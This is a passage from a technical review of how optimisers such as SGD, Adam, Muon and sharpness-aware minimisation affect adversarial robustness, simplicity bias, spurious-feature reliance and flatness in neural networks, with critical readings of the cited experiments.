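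They also compared Muon with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. On WideResNet-34-10, SAM's accuracy under the union of attacks peaked at 40.6% and was 40.5% at the end of training, better than any of the other three optimisers. SAM computes two gradients per step, but the attacks take up most of the computation in adversarial training, so in one comparison training took only 12% longer than with Muon.

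### A limit on the growth of the weights

Yan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect Muon to train stably. Muon's updates have singular values of about 1. With weight decay λ, one step can therefore raise the largest singular value s of a weight matrix to at most

(1 − ηλ)s + η(1 + ε)

where ε now stands for the error in Muon's approximate calculation. The growth and the shrinkage balance when s = (1 + ε)/λ. A matrix that starts below this ceiling can never exceed it.

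The ceiling is much too high to guarantee robustness. It is about 2,200 with the study's weight decay of 0.0005, but the largest singular values Yan and colleagues measured were between roughly 1 and 55. A guarantee for the whole network would use the product of all its layers' ceilings, which is more than 10 billion for just three layers. Yan and colleagues describe the theorem as a statement about stability, not a usable certificate of robustness.

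The size of the singular values also doesn't explain why AdamW does worse. AdamW limits the size of each weight, which also limits the singular values, though the limit may be higher for a large matrix. On PreActResNet-18, AdamW had the smallest singular values of the three optimisers but the lowest robustness. On WideResNet-34-10 and ViT-B, it had the largest singular values.

The ratio between a matrix's largest and smallest singular values fits the results on PreActResNet-18 better. It stayed near 5 on average under Muon and SGD, but rose to about 50 under AdamW within 30 passes. A high ratio means the layer amplifies some directions far more than others. The networks with high ratios were also less robust, but this is a correlation across three optimisers on one architecture, and no one changed the ratio while holding the optimiser fixed.

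### Adversarial training with large steps

SGD's learning rate of 1.0 in these experiments is much larger than the tiny steps that most proofs assume. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, removed this assumption for a linear classifier trained by gradient descent against l∞ attacks. They proved that for any constant learning rate, the weights converge to the same direction, the one with the largest l2 margin over all permitted perturbations of the training examples. An earlier proof required steps exponentially small in the square root of the number of inputs.

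Convergence to the final direction is slow. If directions are represented by vectors of length 1, the remaining distance after t steps is at most of order ln(ln t)/ln t. Feng and Paudice give a dataset of two examples on which the distance shrinks at this rate. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives a distance of about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

Large steps have a further drawback in adversarial training. In ordinary training of a linear classifier, a large learning rate can make the loss fluctuate at first, but the loss eventually falls steadily, and a well-chosen large rate reduces it faster. Feng and Paudice proved that neither the steady fall nor the speedup is guaranteed in adversarial training. For any number of steps T above a certain minimum, they constructed a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a fixed positive level, no matter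 which constant learning rate is used. If training continues forever, the loss on this dataset also rises infinitely often.

The dataset contains a single example with one large input and 16T⁴ tiny ones. The tiny inputs are smaller than the attack, so the best classifier gives them no weight. But the l1 penalty in the adversarial loss pushes every nonzero weight towards zero with a strength that does not depend on the weight's size. If a step is too large for a small weight, it carries the weight past zero, and later steps push it back. These small movements together outweigh the progress on the large input. For T = 100, the construction needs 1.6 billion inputs, so it illustrates a worst case and is weak evidence about typical images. On any fixed dataset that allows a robust linear classifier, the loss still eventually falls to zero.

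Feng and Paudice also trained several kinds of deep network on CIFAR-10 and tracked sharpness, which measures how fast the loss rises when the weights move slightly. In ordinary training, sharpness rose and then hovered around 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In adversarial training, it rose at first and then drifted downwards. Random perturbations of the images did not cause this downward drift. These experiments used gradient descent on the whole training set, so it is unclear whether mini-batch SGD, Adam or Muon would behave the same way.

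### Tuning, checkpoints and weak attacks

Differences in tuning are harder to rule out for robustness than for test accuracy. Ma and colleagues chose each learning rate by its accuracy on clean validation images. Another rate might have given Adam nearly the same accuracy and much better robustness, but they would not have chosen it. Their results therefore show how robust the networks are when engineers tune for accuracy alone, which is common practice, but not the best robustness each optimiser can achieve.

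The comparison by Yan and colleagues is weaker on this point. For CIFAR-10, they state one initial learning rate for convolutional networks (1.0) and one for transformers (0.001). AdamW moves each weight by about the learning rate at every step, so a rate of 1.0 would make its steps about a thousand times larger than the usual default would. If AdamW really trained at that rate, its poor results on convolutional networks are little evidence of how it performs with sensible settings. On ViT-L, they lowered AdamW's rate to 0.00005 to stabilise training, but its accuracy was still close to that of random guessing.

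*Generalist++* (2025) provides separate evidence that Adam suits adversarial training poorly. Its method trains several copies of a network for different goals and combines them. Using Adam instead of SGD for a copy trained on l∞ or l2 attacks noticeably lowered robustness to that attack. Using Adam only for the copy trained on ordinary images gave the highest accuracy on such images, with comparable robustness. Adam had its own initial learning rate of 0.0001, so the result does not depend on giving both optimisers the same rate.

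The choice of checkpoint can change the size of a gap between optimisers or even reverse it. When Yan and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 against l1 attacks alone, they selected the "best" checkpoint only for l∞ robustness. Under l1 attack, SGD scored 33.3% at its "best" checkpoint and 51.0% at its last, while Muon scored 53.6% and 58.2%. Muon's lead was therefore 20 points at the selected checkpoints but 7 at the end of training.

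A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is, and can favour one optimiser if the attack happens to be worse at finding adversarial examples for networks trained with that optimiser. Weak attacks cannot explain the results of Ma and colleagues under Gaussian noise, which involves no search for adversarial examples. Their adversarial tests used AutoAttack, which combines several methods to reduce the risk of overestimating robustness.

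The checks in the Muon study are less reassuring. Yan and colleagues report AutoAttack results for WideResNet-34-10 that match those of their default attack to two decimal places for all three optimisers. AutoAttack is a stronger suite, so a separate run would be unlikely to give exactly the same figures. When this network was trained against l∞ attacks, the optimisers kept the same order under two other attacks of 100 steps each. But for one PreActResNet-18 trained with AdamW, the default l∞ attack left 19% accuracy and one of the 100-step attacks left 42%, so using only the 100-step attack would have made the network seem more than twice as robust.

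Yan and colleagues also tried perturbations made for a different network. These lowered the accuracy of the l∞-trained WideResNet-34-10 by 3 to 4 points for every optimiser, so Muon's higher score in this test mostly reflects its higher accuracy on clean images.

Yan and colleagues do not mention repeating runs with different seeds, so SGD's 1.1-point lead over Muon on PreActResNet-18 could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain AdamW's deficit of 15 to 21 points on the transformers, but a poor choice of learning rate could account for much of it.

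## Experiments on which features an optimiser learns first

Training data often contain several features that each predict the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A very simple rule based on colour goes wrong only on polar bears, while a more complicated rule based on shape could be right almost every time. Networks tend to learn simple or dominant features first, and sometimes learn only those. The strength of this tendency, called simplicity bias, depends partly on the optimiser.

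Simplicity bias helps when the simple feature is the right one. A network biased towards simple patterns is less likely to memorise the quirks of individual training examples, which may partly explain why networks that could fit random labels still generalise. The bias does harm when the simple feature is spurious, such as the water behind the ducks in most photographs of them. A network that had also learned what a duck looks like would do better on a photograph of a duck in a field.

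### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible using that feature alone. They built datasets from features of known simplicity. In a "linear" feature, an input number lies between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so one threshold separates the classes. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate across five bands of values, so separating them takes four thresholds.

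One dataset combined a linear feature with 49 complex five-slab features. Each of the 50 features predicts the label perfectly alone. To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which removes its connection to the label. When they shuffled the linear feature, the networks did no better than chance. When they shuffled the other 49 features instead, the networks still ranked every positive example above every negative one. The same happened with one linear feature and 249 complex ones. The networks were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear one was removed.

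The result also held for images that showed either the digit 0 above a car or the digit 1 above a truck. Four standard architectures classified these images perfectly using only the digit, and shuffling the vehicles had almost no effect on their outputs. One of them, GoogLeNet, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

Relying on a single feature makes a network easy to fool. A classifier that averaged all d features would withstand l2 perturbations of size proportional to √d, because an attacker would have to change many features at once. The trained networks failed under perturbations whose size does not grow with d. One network trained on the digits and vehicles could be fooled on many images by a single perturbation, with 99.3% of the perturbation's allowed size in the digit half.

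The bias can also lower ordinary test accuracy. Shah and colleagues replaced the linear feature with a noisy version that predicts the label only 95% of the time, and kept the more complex features that predict it perfectly. The networks still used only the noisy feature and scored about 95% on new examples. Tuning SGD's learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. On the study's artificial datasets, neither adversarial training nor combining several networks got the networks to use the complex features.

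Shah and colleagues report equally extreme bias with other optimisers, so changing the optimiser does not always remove it. Their datasets are unusual, however, because real images rarely contain one very simple feature that determines the label. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence of a milder bias on natural photographs. Its networks, trained on Imagenette and on photographs of birds, depended mainly on a small number of weighted sums of the input numbers (a low-dimensional projection of the input).

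### Strong directions first, or all at once

A linear network with two layers shows how the optimiser can affect the order of learning. The network computes VUx, where x is the input and U and V are the layers' weight matrices. The correlations between inputs and correct outputs form a matrix, and each of its singular values, s, measures the strength of one pattern that links inputs to outputs. Training starts with tiny weights and has to raise σ, the network's strength on each pattern, from almost zero to s.

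Dragutinović and colleagues compare how gradient descent and Muon do this. They assume that the input numbers are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the layers start out aligned with the patterns, so that each direction evolves separately. If both layers have strength u in some direction, the network has strength σ = u². Gradient descent with tiny steps changes u at the rate u(s − σ). The factor s − σ is the remaining error, and the factor u appears because a change to one layer affects the output only through the other. The network's strength therefore follows

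dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

Growth is slow while σ is small, and its early rate is proportional to s, so strong patterns take off first. Muon makes the singular values of its update equal, so u grows at rate 1 whatever the size of the error, until the direction is complete:

dσ/dt = 2√σ while σ < s, which gives σ = min(t², s) from a start at zero

This equation describes an idealised Muon that has no momentum and computes gradients on the whole dataset. Suppose there are two patterns, with strengths 4 and 1, and the network starts with strength 0.001 in each direction.

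| Time | Gradient descent, strong pattern | Gradient descent, weak pattern | Muon, strong pattern | Muon, weak pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.01 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The unit of time depends on each method's learning rate, so only the order of events can be compared between methods. Under gradient descent, the weak pattern has reached about 2% of its final strength when the strong one has reached 99%. Under Muon, both grow at the same rate, and the weak one finishes first because its final strength is lower.

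Gradient descent learns patterns one at a time, and between them it almost stops near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although the loss could still fall. Muon avoids these delays, which is one reason it trains quickly. But Muon also skips a stage that gradient descent passes through, in which the network has learned only the strongest pattern.

Both methods end at the same solution in this example, because only one product VU fits the data. But the order of learning can affect the final network if training stops early or if several solutions fit. Adam probably has an effect similar to Muon's. Dragutinović and colleagues point out that sign descent follows the same equation as idealised Muon when each layer is a diagonal matrix.

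### Adam and spurious features

If Adam learns weak features sooner than SGD, it might rely less on a dominant spurious feature. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *The Rich and the Simple*, using a proof and experiments on several datasets.

The proof concerns points in a plane, with negative examples in one cluster on the left and positive examples in two clusters on the right, one higher and one lower. The most accurate boundary bends around the negative cluster. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that gradient flow turns every hidden unit of a two-layer ReLU network to the horizontal, much as in feature averaging, so the network learns a straight vertical boundary. Sign descent produces a bent boundary. If a positive unit leans slightly upwards, its update has a small upward part, and taking signs makes that part as large as the horizontal part, so the unit ends up on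 the diagonal.

The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a linear loss that training can lower without limit. In an experiment with 5,000 examples and a standard classification loss, Adam again learned a bent boundary, while gradient descent learned a nearly straight one. The bend improved test accuracy by only 0.32 percentage points.

The differences were larger on some of the datasets with a spurious feature:

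- **Coloured digits.** The network separates the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2. A small patch in the corner is red for one class and green for the other, and the test images have the colours swapped.
- **Dominoes.** This is the set of digits above vehicles used by Shah and colleagues, except that the digit now matches the vehicle in only 95% of the training images.
- **Boolean features.** A complicated rule on eight binary inputs always gives the label, and one other input agrees with it 90% of the time.
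- **Waterbirds and CelebA.** The network sorts birds into land and water species, or people into blond and not blond. The spurious features are the background and the person's gender.
- **MultiNLI and CivilComments.** The network judges whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, or whether an online comment is toxic. The spurious features are words such as "not" and mentions of demographic groups.

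For most of these datasets, Vasudeva and colleagues report worst-group accuracy. They group the test examples by label and spurious feature, and report accuracy on the group where the network does worst. This is usually a group in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label.

| Dataset and measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, colours swapped | 66.6 | 86.0 |
| Dominoes, worst group | 0.8 | 14.2 |
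| Dominoes, worst group after retraining the last layer | 71.0 | 84.7 |
| Boolean features, average accuracy | 89.6 | 97.9 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| CelebA, worst group | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| MultiNLI, worst group | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 43.7 | 69.6 |

Adam did better in every row, but the gaps on Waterbirds and CelebA, the two datasets of natural photographs, are smaller than the variation between runs. The evidence that Adam helps with realistic images is therefore weak. On CivilComments, SGD's average accuracy was also about 11 points lower than Adam's, which suggests that SGD trained the network poorly overall. MultiNLI is better evidence, because the average accuracies differed by less than two points while the worst-group accuracies differed by 13. However, Vasudeva and colleagues tried two learning rates for Adam and only one for SGD on both language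 datasets.

Adam's 14% on Dominoes is still far worse than guessing. When the digit matched the vehicle in 99% of training images, worst-group accuracy was 0.0% with SGD and 0.2% with Adam. This helps reconcile the results with those of Shah and colleagues, who used training images in which the digit always matched. If the simple feature is wrong in almost no training examples, networks trained with either optimiser follow it.

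Much of the failure lies in the last layer. Vasudeva and colleagues kept each network's other layers fixed and fitted a new last layer to a small balanced dataset, in which the digit no longer predicted the vehicle. This raised the SGD network's worst-group accuracy from 0.8% to 71%, a much larger gain than switching to Adam gave. The SGD network's earlier layers had therefore learned to recognise the vehicles, but its original last layer made little use of that information. The Adam network was still more accurate after retraining, so its earlier layers represented the vehicles better.

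The size of the gap can depend on how the starting weights are drawn. On the Boolean data, SGD scored 95% to 96% with three other initialisation methods, only about two or three points behind Adam. In the runs reported in the table, networks trained with either optimiser learned the spurious feature early. Its influence then faded in the Adam networks as they learned the full rule, but persisted in the SGD networks.

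These results are compatible with Ma and colleagues' finding that SGD gives networks that are more robust to noise and adversarial attacks, because the experiments measure different things. Using more features helps if a dominant feature becomes misleading, but noise or an attacker can disturb each additional feature. Ma and colleagues' Adam networks were sensitive to image frequencies that mattered little for classification. An engineer's choice of optimiser could therefore depend on whether they are more worried about spurious backgrounds or noisy cameras.

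### A bright pixel that changes the ranking

Vasudeva and colleagues note that whether simple or rich features are better depends on the problem. Dragutinović and colleagues demonstrated this with images that contain two features of adjustable strength. They added one pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that depends on the digit, so that the digit and the pixel each predict the label perfectly. They trained a small convolutional network with SGD, Adam or Muon, using the best learning rate they found for each optimiser.

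The test images showed which feature each network followed by pairing a digit with the pixel for a different class, such as a 7 with the pixel that belongs to a 6. With the pixel at its default brightness, the SGD network followed the digit more often, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Both features were present in the last hidden layer of both networks, so the networks differed in how much weight the output gave each feature. The SGD network still followed the digit more often after training for ten times as long.

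Whether SGD or Muon did better on images without the pixel depended on the pixel's brightness. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the stronger feature, so SGD's bias towards strong features favoured the digit and SGD did better. When the pixel was bright, this bias favoured the pixel and Muon did better. The ranking also reversed with brightness when 5% or 10% of the training images lacked the pixel. Adam could also do worse than SGD, contrary to what the results of Vasudeva and colleagues might suggest.

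This comparison uses each network as it was at the point in training when it classified the most images correctly without help from the pixel. An engineer could find that point only with images in which the spurious feature is absent or misleading. The same images could also be used to retrain the last layer, as in the Dominoes experiment.

### Shared structure and memorisation

Learning strong patterns first can also help a network learn what several tasks have in common. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a linear network that has seven input sources and seven output destinations, a toy version of a model that handles text, images and sound. The task is always to turn one of four numbers into a particular output vector, but each source represents the numbers with different input vectors. Each source has its own first layer, each destination has its own last layer, and all share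 a 64-by-64 matrix in the middle.

The network was trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and destination. It could learn a separate mapping for each of these pairings or translate every source into a common code that works for all 49. With SGD, the network learned the common code and gave correct outputs for the 35 unseen pairings. With a simplified version of Muon that lacks momentum, it fitted the 14 training pairings equally well but failed on the others. The shared matrix had a rank of about 4 under SGD, which is the number of dimensions the task needs, and a much higher effective rank under simplified Muon.

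A likely reason is that every training pairing contributes to the gradient of a shared pathway. Under gradient descent, the shared pathway therefore grows faster than pathways that each serve a single pairing, and it can fit the data before they have grown much. Simplified Muon removes this advantage because its updates have equal singular values.

Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference in a small two-layer transformer trained to continue sequences that step around a circle of eight numbers. For example, a step of +3 from 1 gives 1, 4, 7, 2, 5 and so on. The researchers trained the network on sequences with steps of +1, +2, +3, −1 and −3, then tested it on sequences with a step of −2. When trained with SGD, the network predicted the −2 sequences nearly as well as the +2 sequences, but when trained with Muon, it predicted them poorly.

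The theory for a simplified transformer suggests why. Transformer layers contain attention heads, which gather information from other positions in the sequence. Dragutinović and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, gradient descent trains these heads one at a time, while idealised Muon trains them all at once. In the circle task, the SGD network relied mainly on one head, while the Muon network relied on its heads more evenly.

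SGD's success was fragile, though. It disappeared when Dragutinović and colleagues made any one of the following changes:

- They replaced squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.
- They added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network.
- They added the fully connected layers that normally follow attention.
- They reduced the rank of each attention head from 12 to 8 or 4.

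Language models normally have the features in the first three changes, so the experiment gives little reason to expect SGD to find more shared structure in them. Adam and AdamW also failed on the unseen step in the original version of the task, as did Muon with added weight decay. Introducing the steps gradually did not help Muon either. AdamW did better when the experimenters trained a single head first and then gradually allowed more of the weights to change, but the outcome varied greatly with the learning rate. This supports the idea that the order in which parts of the network learn matters.

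### How small batches change Muon

The equation for Muon leaves out the noise that random batches add to the gradient. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) argued in *From Parallel to Sequential* that this noise can restore the tendency to learn strong patterns first.

In the two-layer linear network, Muon's step in each direction depends only on the sign of the remaining error. Suppose the error is 0.4 in one direction and 0.1 in another. Without noise, both steps would be 1. If the batch adds random noise with standard deviation 1, the noisy error has the correct sign 65.5% of the time in the first direction and 54.0% in the second. The average steps are 0.31 and 0.08, so the network moves almost four times as far in the first direction. When the noise is large compared with the error, the average step is therefore roughly proportional to the error, as it is under gradient descent.

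Jacobs and Burkholz derived the average behaviour of a two-layer network when the noise is large and shrinks along with the loss. Apart from a change in the unit of time, it is

dσ/dt = √σ(s − σ)

Gradient descent has σ in place of √σ, which makes early growth slower and separates the patterns more clearly. In the example with strengths 4 and 1, when the strong pattern is 99% complete, the weak one has reached about 83% of its final strength under the √σ equation and 2% under gradient descent. The √σ equation therefore restores only part of the separation. In a linear network with L layers, √σ becomes σ^(1−1/L), so the separation grows with depth.

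When Jacobs and Burkholz trained a two-layer linear network with Muon on one example at a time, the network learned five patterns largely one after another, a clearer order than the equation predicts. They suggest the equation underestimates the effect because it treats the noise as equally strong in every direction.

Noise can also change the final solution. One experiment used a 20-layer linear network with diagonal weight matrices, trained on 40 examples of 100 numbers each, where only five of the numbers affected the correct output. Sign descent on the full dataset fitted the examples using many of the inputs and recovered the true rule badly. With one example per step, it found the five relevant inputs. Adding artificial noise to the full gradient also worked, so the improvement came from the noise.

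Similarly, in the Gaussian-cluster experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues, Adam's boundary was less bent with batches of 50 than with the full dataset. But small batches do not guarantee that Muon learns shared structure. In the task with seven sources and destinations, simplified Muon still memorised with batches of only 14 examples. The transformer experiment used batches of 512 sequences, and the digit experiment used batches of 64 images. Neither study establishes how much noise a given task would need.

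### Batch size in a language model

Jacobs and Burkholz also trained a language model with 162 million weights on 3.2 billion tokens, using Muon for most of its weight matrices. They varied the batch size, keeping the learning rate fixed in some runs and raising it in proportion to the batch size in others. They then measured the effective rank of each matrix, which describes how evenly its singular values are spread. A matrix with n equal singular values has an effective rank of n, and one with a single dominant value has an effective rank near 1. The table gives the total effective rank over all the matrices, averaged over three seeds.

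| Sequences per batch | Effective rank, fixed rate | Validation accuracy, fixed rate | Effective rank, scaled rate | Validation accuracy, scaled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 42,928 | 40.79% | 42,928 | 40.79% |
| 512 | 43,040 | 40.48% | 42,952 | 40.71% |
| 1,024 | 43,182 | 40.18% | 43,048 | 40.78% |

Smaller batches gave lower effective ranks, as the theory predicts. The differences were very small, though larger than the variation between seeds. Quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by 0.6% with a fixed learning rate and by 0.3% with a scaled one. The effect was larger in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, where the effective rank of the matrix that determines what the attention heads attend to rose by about 42% between the smallest and largest batches.

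The number of training steps could also explain the language-model result. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so the largest batch allowed only a quarter as many steps as the smallest. Random starting matrices have a high effective rank, and a model whose weights have moved less from their starting values may keep more of it. This would also explain why the effect was weaker when the learning rate rose with the batch size. Jacobs and Burkholz did not train the model with SGD or AdamW for comparison, or test it on spurious features or shifted data. A lower effective rank suggests a simpler network, but does not show that the network relies on the right features.

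### How far the toy tasks apply to large models

Adam and Muon both enlarge the weak parts of an update relative to the strong ones, whether the network has two weights or is a large transformer. It is much less certain whether this makes a noticeable difference to a finished language model. In the toy tasks, the experimenters knew which features were strong and which were spurious, and even there the brightness of one pixel changed which optimiser did better. Nobody has a comparable list of strong and spurious features for the text that language models train on.

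Most of these experiments also compare SGD with another optimiser, but engineers do not yet know how to train large language models stably with SGD and usually choose between AdamW and Muon. The theory gives little guidance on that choice, because idealised versions of both learn features in parallel, and both failed to find the shared structure in the circle task.

The more direct comparisons of Adam and Muon concern memory. Dragutinović and colleagues cite one study in which Muon was better than Adam at learning biographical facts that appeared with different frequencies in the training data, and another in which GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, memorised more when trained and fine-tuned with Muon than with Adam or SGD. We would expect both results from an optimiser that learns weak patterns early. Memorising a rare pattern is useful when it is a fact someone will ask about, but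 harmful when it is an error or private information.

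## Whether flat solutions are safer solutions

A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss, and sharp if they raise it quickly. Many researchers have hoped that flat solutions work better on new data, and some optimisers are designed to find them. This hope combines three claims that need separate evidence: that flat solutions have higher test accuracy, that they are more robust to changes in the input, and that flatness causes either advantage.

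### Why flatness might help

At a solution where the gradient is zero, moving the weights by a small vector u changes the loss by about ½uᵀHu, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, and is the usual measure of worst-case sharpness. Its trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, measures how much the loss rises on average when the weights move at random.

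Suppose the training loss is 50w₁² + 0.5w₂², so the Hessian's eigenvalues are 100 and 1. Moving w₁ by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5, while moving w₂ by the same amount raises it by only 0.005. Now suppose the test loss has the same shape, but its minimum is shifted by 0.1. The trained network's test loss is then 0.5 above the minimum if the shift is along w₁, but only 0.005 above it if the shift is along w₂. A flat solution therefore tolerates a larger mismatch between training and test data.

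Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who proposed searching for flat minima in the 1990s, argued instead that weights in a flat region need fewer digits of precision, so the solution has a shorter description, and simple solutions tend to generalise. According to a summary by Pascanu and colleagues, they also argued that the noise in stochastic gradients keeps training from settling in a narrow valley. Small batches give noisier gradients, so they should lead to flatter solutions. In 2016, Keskar and colleagues found that networks trained with large batches did reach sharper minima and had higher test error.

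Large steps have a similar effect even without noise. In a valley with loss ½hw², each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If h exceeds 2/η, every step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, and training leaves the valley. This is why sharpness hovered around 2/η in the ordinary training runs of Feng and Paudice.

### Changing the sharpness without changing the network

In 2017, Dinh and colleagues pointed out that one can change a network's sharpness without changing anything it computes. Take a network with one hidden unit,

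f(x) = a·max(0, bx)

and multiply a by 10 while dividing b by 10. The two factors cancel, so every output stays the same. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with label 1, so the squared error is (ab − 1)² for positive weights. At a = b = 1, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 4. At a = 10 and b = 0.1 it is about 200, because a small change to b now has ten times the effect on the output.

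Every flat solution of a ReLU network therefore has sharp versions with the same test accuracy and robustness, so flatness measured in this way cannot be necessary for either. The objection is weaker against comparisons of trained networks, since training may seldom reach these sharp versions. In this example, gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so a network that starts with balanced weights stays balanced.

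Researchers responded with measures that such rescaling does not change. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. If both weights can change by up to 10%, the product ab can rise to 1.21 and the loss to 0.044, whether the weights are (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). If each can instead change by up to 0.1, the loss can rise to 0.044 at (1, 1) but to 1.04 at (10, 0.1). Another measure, relative flatness, offsets the effect of rescaling by combining the curvature at the last layer with the size of that layer's weights.

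Even adaptive sharpness depends on how confident the network is. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that once a linear classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its weights drives its adaptive sharpness towards zero without changing the classes it predicts. Dividing the network's output scores by their standard deviation before measuring sharpness can correct for this.

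### Training for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, tries to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights:

minimise over w: max L(w + u), where the maximum is over all u with ‖u‖₂ ≤ ρ

Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so SAM approximates it. Each update has two steps:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights and move uphill to w + u, where u = ρg/‖g‖₂.
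2. Compute the gradient at w + u, return to w and apply that second gradient there: w ← w − η∇L(w + u).

To first order, SAM's second gradient is the gradient of L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖₂, so SAM also penalises points where the loss is steep. SGD or Adam can use this gradient, but SAM needs roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training.

Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, trained three kinds of image classifier on ImageNet with and without SAM. They used only basic image preprocessing and tuned the learning rate and weight decay before adding SAM. ImageNet-C contains the test photographs with noise, blur and other damage added. Each cell gives the value without SAM, then with it.

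| Network | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (convolutional) | 179.8 / 42.0 | 78.5 / 79.3 | 50.0 / 52.2 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 738.8 / 20.9 | 74.6 / 79.9 | 46.6 / 56.5 |
| Mixer-B/16 (neither convolution nor attention) | 1,644.4 / 22.5 | 66.4 / 77.4 | 33.8 / 48.8 |

SAM found flatter and more accurate solutions for all three networks, and helped most where the original solution was sharpest. Accuracy rose more on damaged images than on clean ones. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same classes, the transformer gained 6.3 points but ResNet-152 gained 0.4.

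These results fit the view that flatness improves accuracy. But SAM also raised the transformer's training loss from 0.65 to 0.82, so the model fitted the training images less closely, and it reduced the number of active hidden units. Either change could have improved accuracy on new images.

### SAM and adversarial attacks

Perturbing weights is closely related to perturbing inputs. If a layer computes Wx, changing the input by δ adds Wδ to its output, and a suitable change to W would add the same vector. Training a network to tolerate changes to its weights might therefore also make it tolerate changes to its inputs. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training PreActResNet-18 on ordinary images and attacking it with AutoAttack at an l2 size of 32/255, or about 0.13. The table gives percentages of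 correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 93.9 | 13.9 | 76.0 | 3.4 |
| SGD | 94.5 | 31.7 | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4 | 43.6 | 77.7 | 19.6 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 51.8 | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| Adversarial training, l2 size 128/255 | 89.2 | 84.8 | 64.2 | 57.5 |

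SAM improved robustness without lowering clean accuracy, though the attack was mild. The main comparison, a rise from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, is with Adam, and switching from Adam to plain SGD accounts for more than a third of that gain.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using SAM instead of adversarial training when clean accuracy matters more, but their own results make the case for this less clear. Adversarial training with a much smaller l2 perturbation, 16/255, gave 74.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images and 57.9% on attacked ones. Its clean accuracy was 4.4 points lower than that of SAM at ρ = 0.4, but its accuracy under attack was more than 32 points higher. However, SAM needs much less computation, since their adversarial training took about ten times as much as ordinary training.

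Their theory also predicts a small effect. They analyse a linear classifier on Tsipras and colleagues' data, which has one feature strongly correlated with the label and many weakly correlated features that an attacker can reverse. They calculate the ratio of the weight on the strong feature to the weight on the weak ones. Adversarial training with l∞ attacks half as large as the weak features' average doubles this ratio, while SAM multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ρ², which is less than 1.01 for ρ = 0.1.

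The benefit extends to text. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. Fine-tuning with SAM reduced the success rate of one word-replacement attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%, while accuracy on unmodified reviews stayed almost the same.

The results for corrupted images are less consistent than those of Chen and colleagues. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, networks trained with SAM had an accuracy of 32.6%, compared with 34.9% for SGD and between 36% and 37% for two variants of SAM. These accuracies are oddly low for networks that classify about 94% of clean images correctly, so the comparison is weak evidence.

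Flatness can also help networks that already train on adversarial examples. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured the flatness of the loss on these examples. Networks with a flatter loss were more robust on test images, and flatness fell during robust overfitting. This agrees with the experiments by Yan and colleagues, where SAM was stable. On ViT-B, SAM ended adversarial training with 29.0% accuracy under the union of attacks, ahead of SGD and Muon. But it classified only 57.8% of clean images correctly, compared with 72.0% for SGD.

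### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, worked out how much protection flatness can give. They split a classifier into a feature extractor and a last layer with weights w, and measured the relative sharpness of the last layer. For one example this is

κ = ‖w‖² × (sum of p(1 − p) over the classes) × ‖φ‖²

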